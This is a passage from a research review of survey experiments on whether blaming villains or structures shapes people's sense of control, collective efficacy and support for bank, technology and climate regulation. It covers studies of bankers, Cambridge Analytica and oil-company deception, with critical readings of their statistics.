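Only the questions about immigrants had a significant effect, about a third of a standard deviation. The questions about managers, the nearest equivalent of Bukowski's bankers, had a larger effect on people who were worried about the economy, though this difference was only just significant (P = .049).

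The results fall in the order Bukowski and colleagues would predict, with a higher sense of control when the blame fell on groups of people than when it fell on an abstraction. But the score for managers was only 0.13 points higher than for globalisation, and that difference is uncertain by roughly 0.3 in each direction, so the study cannot show that blaming managers makes people feel more in control than blaming globalisation does. It also gives no sign that blaming globalisation makes people feel powerless, since the sense of control in the globalisation group was, if anything, slightly higher than in the fifth group.

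Blame may also not be what increased the feeling of control. People in the first group only answered questions about immigrants, and they could say that immigrants were not to blame. Left-leaning Germans mostly reject that accusation, yet the study found no difference between left-leaning and right-leaning Germans in how much their feeling of control rose. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that people may feel stronger when they take their own side's position on a divisive issue. If so, a question about bankers might increase the feeling of control as much in people who defend bankers as in people who blame them.

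The German study is not an exact replication either. The researchers borrowed four questions about control over the crisis from the Spanish work, but left them out of the analysis and instead used two about control over life in general. In a second experiment, which had no questions about managers or globalisation, they again found that people felt more in control after a chance to express prejudice against immigrants.

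### From personal control to political hope

In *Hot tempers can help cool the planet*, Sabherwal, Pearson and Sparkman apply the Spanish finding to politics. They argue that blame may make a problem feel more solvable, citing the research in which blaming bankers gave people a stronger feeling of control over their own economic situation than blaming the economic system did. They suggest that seeing a problem as solvable may help mobilise people on issues such as climate change.

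The argument moves from one kind of belief to another. Bukowski's students answered questions such as "To what extent can you control how the economic crisis develops?" That is personal control. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can change something, and nobody in the Spanish experiment needed it to feel better. A man with savings and a secure job may feel that he will get through a recession and be certain that bankers will always get away with it. A woman who has just lost her job may feel that her life is out of control and still believe that a strong union could change the law. A text could help one of these beliefs and hurt the other. (Personal control over a national economy is also an illusion for almost everyone, as Jacobs remarks, whereas collective efficacy can be quite accurate.)

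A restored feeling of control could even make people less willing to act. The Spanish students who considered bankers or Roma also felt less affected by the crisis, and people who feel less affected have less reason to demand that somebody fix it. In another experiment that ISSEP describes, people with a reduced sense of control felt pessimistic about the future unless they read that the American economic system is fair and rewards hard work. The idea that the system already works comforted them, but it also gives people a reason to leave the system alone.

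According to a competing theory, blame leads to action because people regain control by thinking of themselves as members of a group that can get things done, and having an opponent strengthens the group. Hirsch and colleagues think this might explain their result for managers, because "ordinary people" could unite against an economic elite. That would help campaigners, but the experiment did not test it. The questions about control came at the end of the survey, so participants did not go on to say whether they wanted a new law or would join a protest.

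A climate change survey by Sabherwal and colleagues offers more direct support. People who held US government officials responsible for dealing with climate change were more likely to believe that society can manage it. This finding is a correlation, though, and in Iyengar's terms it concerns responsibility for treating the problem rather than for causing it.

### Stories about the system and belief in change

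In *Filling in the Blanks*, Volmert and Lindholm (2025) of the FrameWorks Institute studied how progressive campaigners should talk about a rigged system. They ran four survey experiments with 14,428 Americans between October 2022 and May 2024. They measured collective efficacy directly by asking participants how realistic it is for society to change for the better and how optimistic they are that society can treat everyone fairly.

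They had a good reason to expect fatalism. In nine focus groups, with 54 people in all, participants talked themselves into a corner. They thought that any reform big enough to fix a rigged system would never happen because the riggers would block it, and that the reforms that could happen were too small to matter. (Asked to imagine the best possible 2050, some focus group participants pictured the actor Dwayne Johnson as a unifying president, or AI governing in place of the political parties.)

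The experiments did not show the same despair. In the first, messages describing many ways the system is rigged did not change collective efficacy. In the second, three messages combined a short account of the rigged system with an appeal to people's power to act together, and all three raised efficacy. The control group scored 41.6 out of 100 on the question about changing society, while people who read that "the power lies with the people" scored 47.8. Since the control group read nothing, the encouragement alone may explain the gain, but the account of the rigged system did not cancel it out.

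The proposed remedy also mattered. In the fourth experiment, two messages described society as rigged in the same sweeping terms. One proposed large reforms, such as a maximum wage and a heavy tax on wealth, and the other proposed modest ones, such as a higher minimum wage. Only the message with large reforms raised belief that society can change. A message about one specific problem, employers' power over workers, also raised this belief, though it proposed a smaller remedy, joining a union.

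### Adding villains to the explanation

The first experiment also comes close to a direct test of blaming villains against blaming structures. Every message stated that the system is rigged. The experiment tested all combinations of three additional paragraphs: one on how campaign money buys influence, one on remedies, and one blaming "powerful corporations, dishonest politicians, and unprincipled media organizations".

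The message that included the explanation and the remedies but left out the villains did best. It raised support for breaking up monopolies, taxing very high incomes, funding elections publicly and banning partisan gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party). Adding the villains made it much less effective, according to Volmert and Lindholm.

This result would surprise anyone who assumes that villains help, but it is less certain than it sounds. The researchers compared each message with the control group and did not report a test of the two messages against each other. The eight message groups and the control group had only about 300 people each, so one message could easily reach statistical significance while another with nearly the same effect did not. The villain paragraph also blamed three quite different groups, and a reader who agreed about corporations may have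 objected to the attack on the media.

The second experiment varied the villain. One message blamed billionaires by name (Jeff Bezos, Howard Schultz and Warren Buffett), one blamed named companies such as Amazon, and one blamed "large corporations" in general. Only the general message raised collective efficacy. The message naming companies had no significant effect. The message naming billionaires reduced support for changing the system, and increased support for limited government and the belief that natural forces govern the economy.

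This is the best available test of whether blaming bankers reduces political fatalism, and the answer seems to depend on how the culprits are described. Blaming a broad group can be associated with more hope, while naming individuals did not help and had a downside. But in the Goldman Sachs experiment, a story about one named banker increased support for regulating the market, so the downside may not apply to every villain or outcome.

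Leaving out the government also had a drawback. In the fourth experiment, two messages explained how corporations dominate the economy but barely mentioned the public policies that let them do so. These messages increased support for some economic reforms, but they also strengthened the belief in natural forces, as the messages naming billionaires had. In the institute's later surveys, the questions used to measure this belief include whether "the free market just works well, naturally". People who agree with that are content with the economy rather than fatalistic about changing it.

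FrameWorks Institute's *Claiming Contested Values* (2026) included questions about fatalism, such as whether "No matter what we do, our society's biggest problems can't be fixed," but only in a pilot survey of 997 people. Participants read a text about the harm done by a badly designed economy, a text about the benefits of a well-designed one, or nothing. The three main surveys, with 9,549 people, dropped the fatalism questions but kept those about efficacy, and the last two added questions about willingness to work with others for change. Several messages about freedom raised efficacy in those surveys. In the pilot, the texts about harm tended to reduce support for policies more than the texts about benefits did. Growing fatalism could explain that, but the FrameWorks Institute does not report how the texts affected fatalism, although the pilot measured it.

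## Facebook and Cambridge Analytica: a scandal and support for technology rules

Technology has had a scandal much like those of the banks. In 2015 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, working with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, built a Facebook personality quiz. About 270,000 people logged in, and the app also collected data on their Facebook friends without telling them, for a total of 87 million records. Facebook found out late that year and banned the app, but did not notify users. The public learned of it only in March 2018, from a whistleblower, and American regulators later fined Facebook $5 billion (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026, *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*).

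In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) tested whether reading about the scandal makes people want stricter rules for technology companies. In March 2023, five years after the scandal, they asked people in France, Germany, the UK and the US about their existing views. Ten days later they invited the same people back and gave each one of two articles at random. Both surveys were completed by 3,986 people, about 1,000 in each country.

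The scandal article described how Cambridge Analytica got hold of the data and could use it to aim political messages at particular voters. It also described the later court cases and noted that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had escaped legal liability for the breach. The control article covered the ordinary business of a retailer, such as Office Depot in the US or Next in the UK.

### Four questions about regulation

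The researchers found no established measure of support for technology regulation, so they wrote ten statements and used nine pilot studies to cut them to four. The first is that government should increase its regulation of companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google, and the second is that regulation should stop these companies from profiting from people's private information. The other two, which each mention a drawback, are that government should prevent companies from spreading false or harmful content even if that limits what people can publish and read, and that it should regulate more even if that means fewer innovations like the iPhone. The score is the average of the four answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

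| Outcome | Average effect of the scandal article | Results by country |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | About 0.23 | Significant in all four; 0.32 in the US, 0.10 in the UK |
| Issue salience | 0.44 | Significant in all four; 0.55 in the US and France |
| Intended political participation | Positive and significant | Significant only in Germany and the US |
| Anger | 1.58 | Significant in all four |

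The 0.23 is calculated from the paper's analysis of anger, described below. It is roughly equivalent to every reader changing one of their four answers by one point. The effect is about twice that of the bank scandals in *Banklash*, though the two studies used different questions.

The paper's abstract presents the effect in all four countries as confirming a preregistered hypothesis, but according to a footnote, the researchers had expected no effect on support for regulation in the US, because the big technology companies are based there. The effect in the US was significantly larger than in Britain. In the autumn of 2020, Americans had not responded to the rigged-economy article or to the second article about regulatory capture in banking. It therefore looks unlikely that Americans generally resist stories against business, and the 2020 election season looks like a slightly better explanation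 for those earlier results.

People on the left and right did not respond significantly differently in any of the four countries. Culpepper and colleagues expected this because technology regulation is a "hard" issue, meaning that most voters have no gut reaction to it and parties have not yet taken clear sides. Still, when about 1,000 people are divided by ideology, the estimated gap between left and right is uncertain by perhaps 0.2 points in each direction, so a moderate difference in any one country could have gone undetected.

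### How many people changed sides

The researchers counted people who scored above 4 as strong supporters of regulation. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share of strong supporters rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Among progressives who read it, the share rose from 53% to 63%. The researchers conclude that the coverage created majority support across the political spectrum, although the 50% among centrists and conservatives is only half.

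These figures compare the same people before and after, and the main text gives no matching figures for the control group. People can change their answers for reasons other than the article. In the ten days after they were first asked about technology companies, some will have thought about the subject or noticed it in the news. If strong support also rose by four points among centrists and conservatives in the control group, who read about Office Depot, the scandal article would account for ten of the 14 points.

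A rough calculation suggests that the article accounts for most of the difference. If answers were about as spread out as in the bank study, where the standard deviation was about 0.77, an effect of 0.23 would be 0.3 SD. On a bell curve, that would raise a share of 36% to about 48%, and one of 53% to about 65%, which is close to the observed results. The calculation also shows how a cut-off can make a modest effect look dramatic. Many people score just below the cut-off, and someone who averages exactly 4 becomes a strong supporter by moving a single answer up one point.

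### Whether anger did all the work

In the mediation analysis, the article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger was associated with 0.144 more support for regulation, which gives an effect through anger of 0.23. Culpepper and colleagues report that anger accounts for more than 99% of the article's total effect on salience, participation and support for regulation. The salience figures don't seem to fit that. Each extra point of anger was associated with 0.194 more salience, or 0.31 through anger, which is about 70% of the total effect of 0.44 in the table.

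Even for regulation, the 99% figure may overstate the role of anger, because a new distrust of Facebook could have made readers both angry and keen on new rules. The researchers' supplementary analysis found that the article had an effect only on people who already disliked big technology companies or who could learn something new from it, so information mattered too, either directly or by making people angry.

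They did rule out one simpler possibility, that the article just stirred up people who were angry already. Support for regulation rose by 0.316 among people with little anger at technology firms in the first survey, and by only 0.125 among those with a lot. (The angry ones may already have been near the top of the scale.)

The FrameWorks Institute's message that explained the rigged system without a villain paragraph raised support for several reforms. This is evidence that a structure frame can increase support for regulation without making people angry.

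### People who feel powerless

Technology regulation became more important to some readers of the scandal article between the two surveys. In the first survey, these readers were less inclined than the others to take political action about technology companies. They also trusted government less (by 0.45 points), felt less political efficacy towards big business (by 0.19) and saw their interests as further from those of big business (by 0.35). By the second survey, they were much more willing to sign a petition, contact a representative, join a protest or look up more about the policies. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that scandals mobilise people who have disengaged from politics.

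This result would reassure anyone worried about fatalism, but the comparison behind it is weak. Everyone in the comparison read the scandal article, and the researchers grouped them by how their answers changed afterwards. Someone who first rated the issue 5 out of 5 could not rate it higher, so the people whose rating rose mostly started low, and people who care little about an issue tend not to plan protests about it. Some of them would have given higher answers the second time whatever they read. A better test would group people by their sense of efficacy in the first survey, then compare the effects of the two articles within each group.

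The researchers did run a test like that for the belief that the economy is rigged, which is closer to fatalism than low trust is. The scandal article had a larger effect on people who held this belief less strongly. We would expect the opposite if scandals mainly affected people who were already disillusioned, although people who think the economy is rigged may also have had less room to shift their views.

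The simple comparison between the two articles is the safer evidence. Readers of one article learned that a huge company had let their data get out and escaped liability, which could easily have left them resigned. Instead, on average, they said they were more likely to take political action than readers of the other article. The experiment did not measure afterwards whether they thought action would succeed, and stating an intention to sign a petition takes no effort.

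### A villain with nothing to compare it to

No group in the experiment read a structural account of the same breach. Such an account could have pointed out that other apps could also collect data about users' friends, and that a company that depends on advertising and competes for users' attention has reasons to be generous to app developers. The experiment therefore shows that a villain story raises support for regulation, but not whether it does so more than a structural story would, or more than the news alone that 87 million people had lost control of their data.

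The villain story also mixed two elements, the breach and Meta's escape from liability. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that the escape may have affected readers separately from the breach. Someone who learns that the courts could not punish a company has a reason to want a new law, whatever they think of the company. Still, a story about Facebook alone increased support for rules that would also bind Amazon and Google. This is further evidence against the worry that a culprit distracts people from general reform, but the survey had no question about punishing only Facebook, which readers might have liked even more.

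In *Media effects revisited*, the same three researchers, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, came closer to the missing comparison by studying the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They combined surveys of people who had followed the real news with an experiment on 968 Americans. In the surveys, 41% of Republicans but only 18% of Democrats blamed the moral failings of FTX's executives. Democrats who had heard of the scandal were more supportive of cryptocurrency regulation than Democrats who had not, while Republicans who had heard of it were less supportive than those who had not.

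In the experiment, everyone in the treatment group read the same article, which blamed both the founder's secret diversion of clients' money and the unclear rules that made fraud easier. This time Republicans' support for regulation rose by 0.23 points, while Democrats' support did not change. One plausible explanation is that Republicans had heard mainly about a crook, and changed their minds once they also read about the rules. If so, blaming only a villain can leave people without a reason to want a law, and adding a structural cause gives them one. But the experiment did not test the two causes separately, and the researchers had not predicted the party difference. Democrats also already averaged 4.18 out of 5, so their support may have had little room to rise.

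### Blaming users, and trusting the company

Experiments that directly compare blaming users, firms and business models for the same technological harm are hard to find. One experiment, described by Nautilus, used a framing that locates the problem in the user. Some Instagram users encountered the idea of social media "addiction" before assessing their own use, while others assessed their use first. Those who encountered the idea first felt less in control, blamed themselves more and wanted more strongly to cut down. The result does not show what those users would want from government.

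Blaming a firm does not automatically lead people to demand state action, since someone can hold Facebook responsible for a harm and conclude that Facebook should fix it. Fortune (2024) reported a seven-country survey in which only 38% of Americans wanted government to have a significant role in online safety, the lowest share of any country. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports that people in eight countries would rather leave content policies to the platforms.

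The best evidence on trust comes from the real breach. Facebook set up a page where users could check whether the app had taken their data. Schlackl and colleagues surveyed 380 users before and after, and found that those whose data had been taken lost somewhat more trust in Facebook than those whose data had not. Six months later, among the 183 who answered again, the difference had disappeared. Both groups had lived through the scandal, so the study cannot show how much trust Facebook lost overall. It suggests that a personal grievance against a company can fade quickly, which matters because Culpepper's readers answered straight after reading.

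### The case that scandals are good for democracy

Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026) builds a political theory on these experiments. The authors borrow the term "latent opinion" from the political scientist V. O. Key for views that stay out of sight until something activates them. A scandal does so partly by creating common knowledge: people learn what the company did, and also that everyone else has learned it and is angry. (The experiments leave this out, since each person read the article alone.)

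In California the Cambridge Analytica scandal helped Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who wanted to put a privacy law to a referendum. As Culpepper told Grossmann, the scandal convinced state legislators that the measure would pass, so in 2018 they passed a law themselves, which they could later amend. Companies began trying to weaken it. Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020 with a stricter version that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56% voted for it. According to Culpepper, Amazon responded by drafting a milder law for Virginia to stop California's from becoming the national standard.

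Grossmann raised the objection most relevant to villain frames, that other companies can call the culprits bad apples and carry on. Lee conceded that they probably can, and that the average effect of all scandals might not be very big or very positive. But he argued that public discontent grows each time companies do this, which makes the next scandal more dangerous to them. None of the experiments tests whether discontent builds this way. If the public instead gets used to scandals, each new one would have less effect.

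Reviewers have been sceptical of the book for other reasons. The review in *Prospect* notes that political scandals also used to change politics, until partisans stopped agreeing on what the scandals meant, and raises the question of whether corporate scandals are losing their effect in the same way. The media scholar Dave Karpf, who admires the book, thinks it underrates a backlash by billionaires against the public. A scandal needs a news programme like *60 Minutes* to reach a mass audience, and the Ellison family now owns the network that broadcasts the programme. Cairncross writes in *Corporations Behaving Badly* that the book "does not always hang comfortably together".

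Culpepper expects AI to be the next test. He told Grossmann that majorities of voters on both left and right want AI regulated while their leaders hold back, and that a safety failure or a financial crash could turn that demand into major regulation. The Facebook experiment makes this plausible for a company that voters do not associate with a party. FTX was also in an industry few people understood, but its founder was a prominent Democratic donor, and the public split over what had gone wrong. The heads of the largest technology companies were prominent guests at Donald Trump's second inauguration, so an AI scandal involving one of them might divide voters in the same way.

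## Climate change: blaming oil companies, consumers or everyone

The Facebook experiment offered readers only one culprit. Climate change has several possible culprits, because oil companies sell the fuel, drivers burn it, and the economy is built around it. Researchers can therefore keep the harm the same and change who gets the blame. The possible culprits also include the readers themselves, which was not the case with the banks or Facebook.

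### Plastic waste: consumers or manufacturers

In *Playing the blame game* (2024), Mayer and Kohl gave American students one of two short texts about plastic waste. One blamed consumers, with a photo of a woman drinking from a bottle, and the other blamed manufacturers, with a photo of a plastic bottle factory. The wording was otherwise nearly identical, so the contrast is cleaner than in most of the bank experiments. However, there was no control group. The students answered questions on scales from 1 to 5.

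| Outcome | Text blaming consumers (51 students) | Text blaming manufacturers (62 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for rules on consumers | 3.68 | 4.10 |
| Support for rules on manufacturers | 4.64 | 4.71 |
| Belief that one's own actions make a difference | 3.59 | 3.75 |

Students who read that consumers were to blame were 0.36 SD less supportive of rules for consumers. The students were consumers themselves, and Mayer and Kohl think the accusation made them defensive. They cite an earlier experiment in which Americans supported climate policy less after a news story about their own country's part in climate change than after one about China's.

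The result is shaky. Mayer and Kohl report a P-value of .036 from a one-sided test, which counts differences in one direction only. The usual two-sided test gives about .07, above the conventional cut-off of .05. They also dropped nearly two-thirds of their original 310 students for failing an attention check or reading too fast. Reading speed could depend on which text a student got, so the students who remained in the two groups may have differed before they read the texts.

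Support for rules on manufacturers did not differ detectably, but the study had little chance of finding a difference. Average support was close to the maximum of 5 in both groups, which had only 51 and 62 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53 SD, but less than a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.2 SD, which is larger than any article in *Banklash* achieved. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD reliably takes nearly 400 people per group.

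Mayer and Kohl defend their sample size with a rule of thumb that 20 to 30 people per group are enough to find medium effects. But with 25 per group, an experiment would miss an effect of 0.5 SD more than half the time. The study leaves open whether blaming manufacturers makes people want to regulate them. It also found no significant difference in whether students thought their own actions would help.

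### Personal or collective causes

Larger experiments, published in 2016, compared blaming the reader with blaming nobody in particular. Some participants spent a few minutes answering the question "In what ways do you cause climate change?" in writing. Others answered "In what ways is climate change caused?", with a note that people produce emissions collectively. A control group wrote about their daily routine. The researchers then told everyone that one participant in a hundred would win $100, and asked how much of the prize they would donate to the climate work of the National Audubon Society, a wildlife conservation organisation.

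Among 1,215 people affiliated with the Audubon Society, those who wrote about collective causes pledged $5.55 more than the control group, an increase of 7% or 0.16 SD. Writing about their own emissions did not significantly change pledges. The researchers repeated the experiment with 304 online workers, who had no connection to Audubon and pledged far less. In this group, those who wrote about collective causes pledged $7 more than those who wrote about their own emissions, an increase of about 50% (0.30 SD). They exceeded the control group by a similar amount, but that difference fell just short of significance.

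A few days later, 78% of the online workers took a second survey, and the gap between the two essay groups was still $6.80. The essay may have had a lasting effect, or people may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Of those who had pledged nothing the first time, 84% pledged nothing again.

In a third experiment, the researchers asked 451 people how likely they were to cut their own emissions. Those who had written about collective causes said they were more likely to than those who had written about personal ones (0.26 SD), with the control group in between. So thinking about everyone's emissions did not give people an excuse to do nothing, which is the usual worry about spreading the blame.

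However, the collective essay was not a structure frame, because its instructions listed cars, aeroplanes and heating as sources of emissions without explaining why people or companies keep using them. The experiments also measured a donation and a personal intention, and someone might give money to a conservation group without wanting a new law. Accusing the reader did not help in any of these experiments or in the plastics study.

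### Companies that escape the cost

*Who Pays for Climate Policy?* (Gettins and Meister, 2025) tested a complaint about companies in an experiment with about 1,600 people in Germany. Each person read one statement, presented as a typical answer from an earlier survey. One group read that ordinary people often have to pay for climate policy "while large companies hardly take responsibility". The control group read that climate policy is important and that politicians should act more decisively.

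The complaint made people agree more (by 0.27 SD) that climate policy is mostly an elite project that ignores ordinary people. It had no significant effect on satisfaction with democracy or on general hostility to elites. In this case, blaming companies seems to have made people resent the policy, whereas a campaigner would want them to resent the companies.

Blame may not be the reason, however. Another statement had almost the same effect (0.28 SD) without mentioning companies. It complained that taxes and levies make life hard for people on low and middle incomes. The control statement also argued for climate policy, which may have widened both gaps. Gettins and Meister did not measure support for particular policies after the statements, so the results don't show whether readers wanted less climate policy or a version that makes companies pay. The complaint about companies had a larger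 effect on left-leaning voters, who seem at least as likely to have wanted companies to pay.

### Pariahs and villains

Campaigners for divestment urge universities, churches and other institutions to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies, partly to turn the companies into pariahs. Four experiments published in 2023 tested whether news of divestment changes public opinion. In the first three, participants in the US (1,629 people), India (711) and South Africa (575) read an invented news article in which 1,000 organisations considered divestment and, depending on the version, either went ahead or decided against it. In the fourth, with 1,030 Americans, some participants watched a real campaign video and a control group received no information.

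None of the four experiments found a significant effect on support for climate policies, and there was no consistent effect on opinions of fossil fuel companies. People who read about divestment generally thought it was becoming more common, so they had taken in the message. The first American experiment had about 700 people on each side of the main comparison, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.15 SD, so its null result is much more informative than the plastics result.

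But the article was about the decisions of a thousand organisations to avoid investing in the companies. Unlike the scandal articles about banks and Facebook, it did not accuse the companies of lying or breaking the law, so it gave readers much less to be angry about.

In *Virality*, Gehring and Grigoletto (2025) used language models to identify the heroes, villains and victims in Twitter posts about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. Posts with such characters spread further than neutral ones, and villains increased the spread most. In online experiments, reading one such story changed what people thought of the character but not their support for specific policies. People also remembered the characters better, but not the facts.

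A single article was enough in the Facebook experiment, perhaps because fewer people had already picked a side on technology regulation than on climate policy, which people have heard debated for decades.

### What oil companies knew

Campaigners most often accuse oil companies of deception, a more specific charge than greed. The "Exxon Knew" campaign says that Exxon understood climate change half a century ago and deceived the public about it. Lake Research Partners' *Phasing Out of Fossil Fuels Messaging RCT* (2024) included a message of this kind in a randomised test on 3,001 American adults, with about 500 people in each group. All of them were already alarmed or concerned about climate change, so the results provide little evidence about people who need persuading.

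| Message | Opponent in the message | Favour phasing out fossil fuels | Likely to ask Congress for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | | 67% | 41% |
| Carbon removal is a false promise | Corporations that "have lied for decades" | 75% | 50% |
| Physical dangers of warming | People trying to expand fossil fuel use | 76% | 49% |
| Warming will hurt rich and poor | Wealthy people who have shielded themselves so far | 77% | 46% |
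| Clean energy saves money | None | 77% | 42% |
| The US should lead on clean energy | China, as an economic rival | 72% | 44% |

Support for a phase-out rose by eight points among people who read about the lying corporations and by ten among people who read that clean energy saves money. The difference between any two messages is uncertain by about five points in each direction, so the accusation may have worked slightly better or slightly worse than the promise of savings. The savings message blamed nobody, so a villain was not necessary to raise support.

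The results were different for contacting Congress. The message about savings barely changed the share of people who said they were likely to do it, while the one about lying corporations raised it by nine points. The gap between the two messages is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but with five messages and two outcomes, one such gap is not very surprising. People may be willing to support a policy because it saves money but need an opponent before they will write to a politician about it.

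The messages differed in too many ways to establish that. The message about corporations also included the claims that carbon removal would raise food prices and cost trillions of dollars a year, and either claim might prompt someone to write to Congress. Potential Energy Coalition's *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026) advises campaigners to replace moralising with costs that people feel now. Lake Research Partners' results support that advice for winning agreement, but much less for prompting political action.

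Several US states are suing oil companies for misleading the public, and the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, has made ending these lawsuits a top priority for 2026, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Poll*. Vermont and New York have passed the country's first "climate superfund" laws, which the Network for Public Health Law's *Making Polluters Pay for Climate Harms* (2026) describes as part of a strategy to hold major fossil fuel companies financially accountable. The industry, the federal government and some states are resisting.

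Campaigners' polls suggest that the public wants to hold oil companies responsible. In Fraser and Hanley (2024), *This Earth Month, Voters Want to Hold the Biggest Emitters Most Responsible*, 72% of voters were angry to hear what oil companies had known about climate change, and two-thirds supported a climate superfund bill. Center for Climate Integrity's *Public Opinion Research* reports that 71% support suing oil companies, and that support often rises when people hear more about the companies' deception and the costs of climate change. However, these polls did not randomly assign people to hear about the deception, and those who were angry at the companies may already have wanted them to pay.

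People can also support a superfund without believing that anyone lied. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Climate Superfund Bills Use Science to Make Polluters Pay* argues for charging the major producers because of how much carbon pollution they contributed. A good experiment would tell one group about the deception and another only about the companies' share of emissions, then ask both about the same bill.

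### Anger without a culprit

People can become angrier about climate change without being told whom to blame. *The effects of communicating climate change threat* (Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) showed 570 people in the UK one of two videos. One was about Welsh villages that will become impossible to protect from rising seas, and the other explained the physics of greenhouse gases. Anger about climate change averaged 72 out of 100 after the village video and 64 after the physics video, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When participants described their feelings in their own words, those who expressed anger mostly directed it at government and other authorities, and less often at people in general.

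The video about the villages did not directly make people more willing to act on climate change. Angrier people were more willing to act, and a mediation analysis suggested that the video may have had a small indirect effect by making people angrier, though such analyses are weak evidence of causation.

Spaiser and colleagues also studied where people directed their anger. Before the video, they measured whether participants valued conformity and tradition more than independence, which they call an authoritarian predisposition. Afterwards they asked about authoritarian attitudes, such as wanting harsher penalties for criminals. The video about the villages somewhat strengthened these attitudes among people with the predisposition. The researchers think such people dislike being angry at their own leaders, so they redirect the anger at groups who do not conform.

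The evidence for redirected anger is thin, because the study never measured anger at those groups. The researchers inferred this anger from attitudes that people could hold for other reasons. They had also predicted that the video would anger people with authoritarian leanings less than others, but it angered both groups about equally. People with these leanings were less angry about climate change overall, and the theory implies that suppressing this anger makes their attitudes more authoritarian. The estimate for that path was −0.001, practically zero and with the wrong sign. Spaiser and colleagues mention that some of these participants may have been sceptical about climate change and angry about climate measures instead.

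If anger does get redirected, a villain frame might prevent it by giving people a clear target. It might also fail with exactly these people if they see a large national company as one of the authorities they respect. The experiment cannot settle this because neither video named a culprit. (Nor can the earlier experiment in which people who felt less in control blamed oil companies more.)

### Telling people that others are angry

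Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals are powerful partly because people learn that everyone else is angry too. Sabherwal (2021), in *Anger consensus messaging can enhance expectations for collective action*, tested a similar idea in a pilot study and two experiments with 1,529 people in total. Some participants read that Americans are increasingly angry about their country's inaction on climate change. Compared with people who read control messages, they thought more Americans supported climate policy and expected more collective action in future. In the second experiment, with a message written for both Democrats and Republicans, their own support for climate policy also rose. The effects were similar in both parties.

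These messages reported anger at inaction without having to blame a company. They seem to have reduced fatalism, because readers became more confident that others would act, though people can expect action without believing it will succeed.

Messages can also target that belief directly. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages meant to get Americans to speak up, contact politicians and give money for the climate. Among 31,324 people, the most consistently effective message increased such advocacy by up to ten percentage points. It blamed nobody and told participants that letters to officials, donations and marches make a difference (collective efficacy), and that climate action can bring happiness and friendships.

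Other messages in the megastudy came closer to blaming someone. One told Americans that their country was historically responsible for a large amount of emissions. Another combined stories about harm done by institutions or privileged people, such as a celebrity who criticised plastic bags but often flew by private jet, with stories about citizens who had won a change in policy. Because that message contained both kinds of story, even a large effect would not show which kind had caused it.

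### Whether climate change has villains

The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, argues in *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023) that campaigners misidentify the cause of climate change. The essay points out that governments control 14 of the 20 largest oil and gas companies and own about 80% of the world's oil reserves. Countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used 302 exajoules of fossil energy in 2019, compared with 187 for OECD members. Clean alternatives were also very expensive until recently. Solar power cost about $400 per megawatt-hour in 2010, compared with around $70 when the essay appeared.

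This is a structural explanation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because it implies that global emissions would have been almost the same if Exxon had been more honest. The essay still concedes much of the accusation against Exxon, which funded groups that denied climate science and whose chief executive in 1997 called the evidence for human influence on the climate "inconclusive".

The strongest reply is that Exxon's accusers blame it for delaying climate policy as well as for the oil it produced. If the company's lobbying held back US climate policy for 20 years, the share of oil that governments own is irrelevant. Solar panels might have become cheap sooner if governments had supported them earlier, and the essay accepts that innovation could have been faster. Historians and economists would have to work out how much faster, since we can't learn this by asking the public whom they blame.

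Experiments can better test another claim in the essay, that the industry's messages have had little demonstrable effect on public opinion about climate change. Researchers at Boston University found that an ExxonMobil advertisement improved people's opinion of the company's sustainability. A label disclosing that it was an advertisement more than doubled the chance that people recognised it as one. But people who saw the label were just as likely as those who didn't to agree that companies like ExxonMobil were investing heavily in becoming greener.

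That is good evidence that such advertising can protect a company's reputation, but the essay is about what people believe about the climate, so the evidence does not directly contradict it. George Mason University's *New study examines fossil fuel industry communication and its public impacts* describes a review of 64 studies and concludes that remarkably little is known about how the industry's messages affect trust and support for climate policy. The essay is therefore too quick to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the messages had little effect.

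The essay's main practical objection is that blaming oil companies distracts from building clean technology. Lake Research Partners' test offers some evidence against this, since people who read about lying corporations became more supportive of phasing out fossil fuels altogether. But the essay is mostly about how activists spend their time, for example on blocking pipelines or closing nuclear plants, which no survey of the public measures. It also notes that Americans kept buying Exxon's petrol and electing Republicans despite the blame, but this proves little because we don't know what they would have done if nobody had blamed Exxon.

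Campaigners have hoped that outrage would change policy. The essay cites a 2012 workshop where academics, lawyers and advocates discussed combining lawsuits with "a narrative that creates public outrage". The experiments support only part of that hope. Stories with villains spread further, and an accusation of lying may increase willingness to contact Congress among people who already care. But the accusation won no more agreement with a policy than a promise of lower bills did.

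Someone can deny that oil companies are the main cause of climate change and still support action against them. According to the essay, obstruction by the industry should be "uncovered, condemned, and punished", and in many contexts governments should still regulate, tax or sue these companies.

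## Climate change described as a failure of countries to cooperate

The Breakthrough Institute argues that no oil company is the main cause of climate change. A common alternative explanation is that countries fail to cooperate. Each country pays for its own emission cuts, while the benefits spread across the world, so it does best by leaving the cuts to others. Economists call this free-riding. Tingley and Tomz (*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, 2013) quote an estimate by Robert Stavins that almost any government's climate policy costs its own citizens more than it benefits them. If so, countries are in the same position as the two firms in the payoff table, which both release early.

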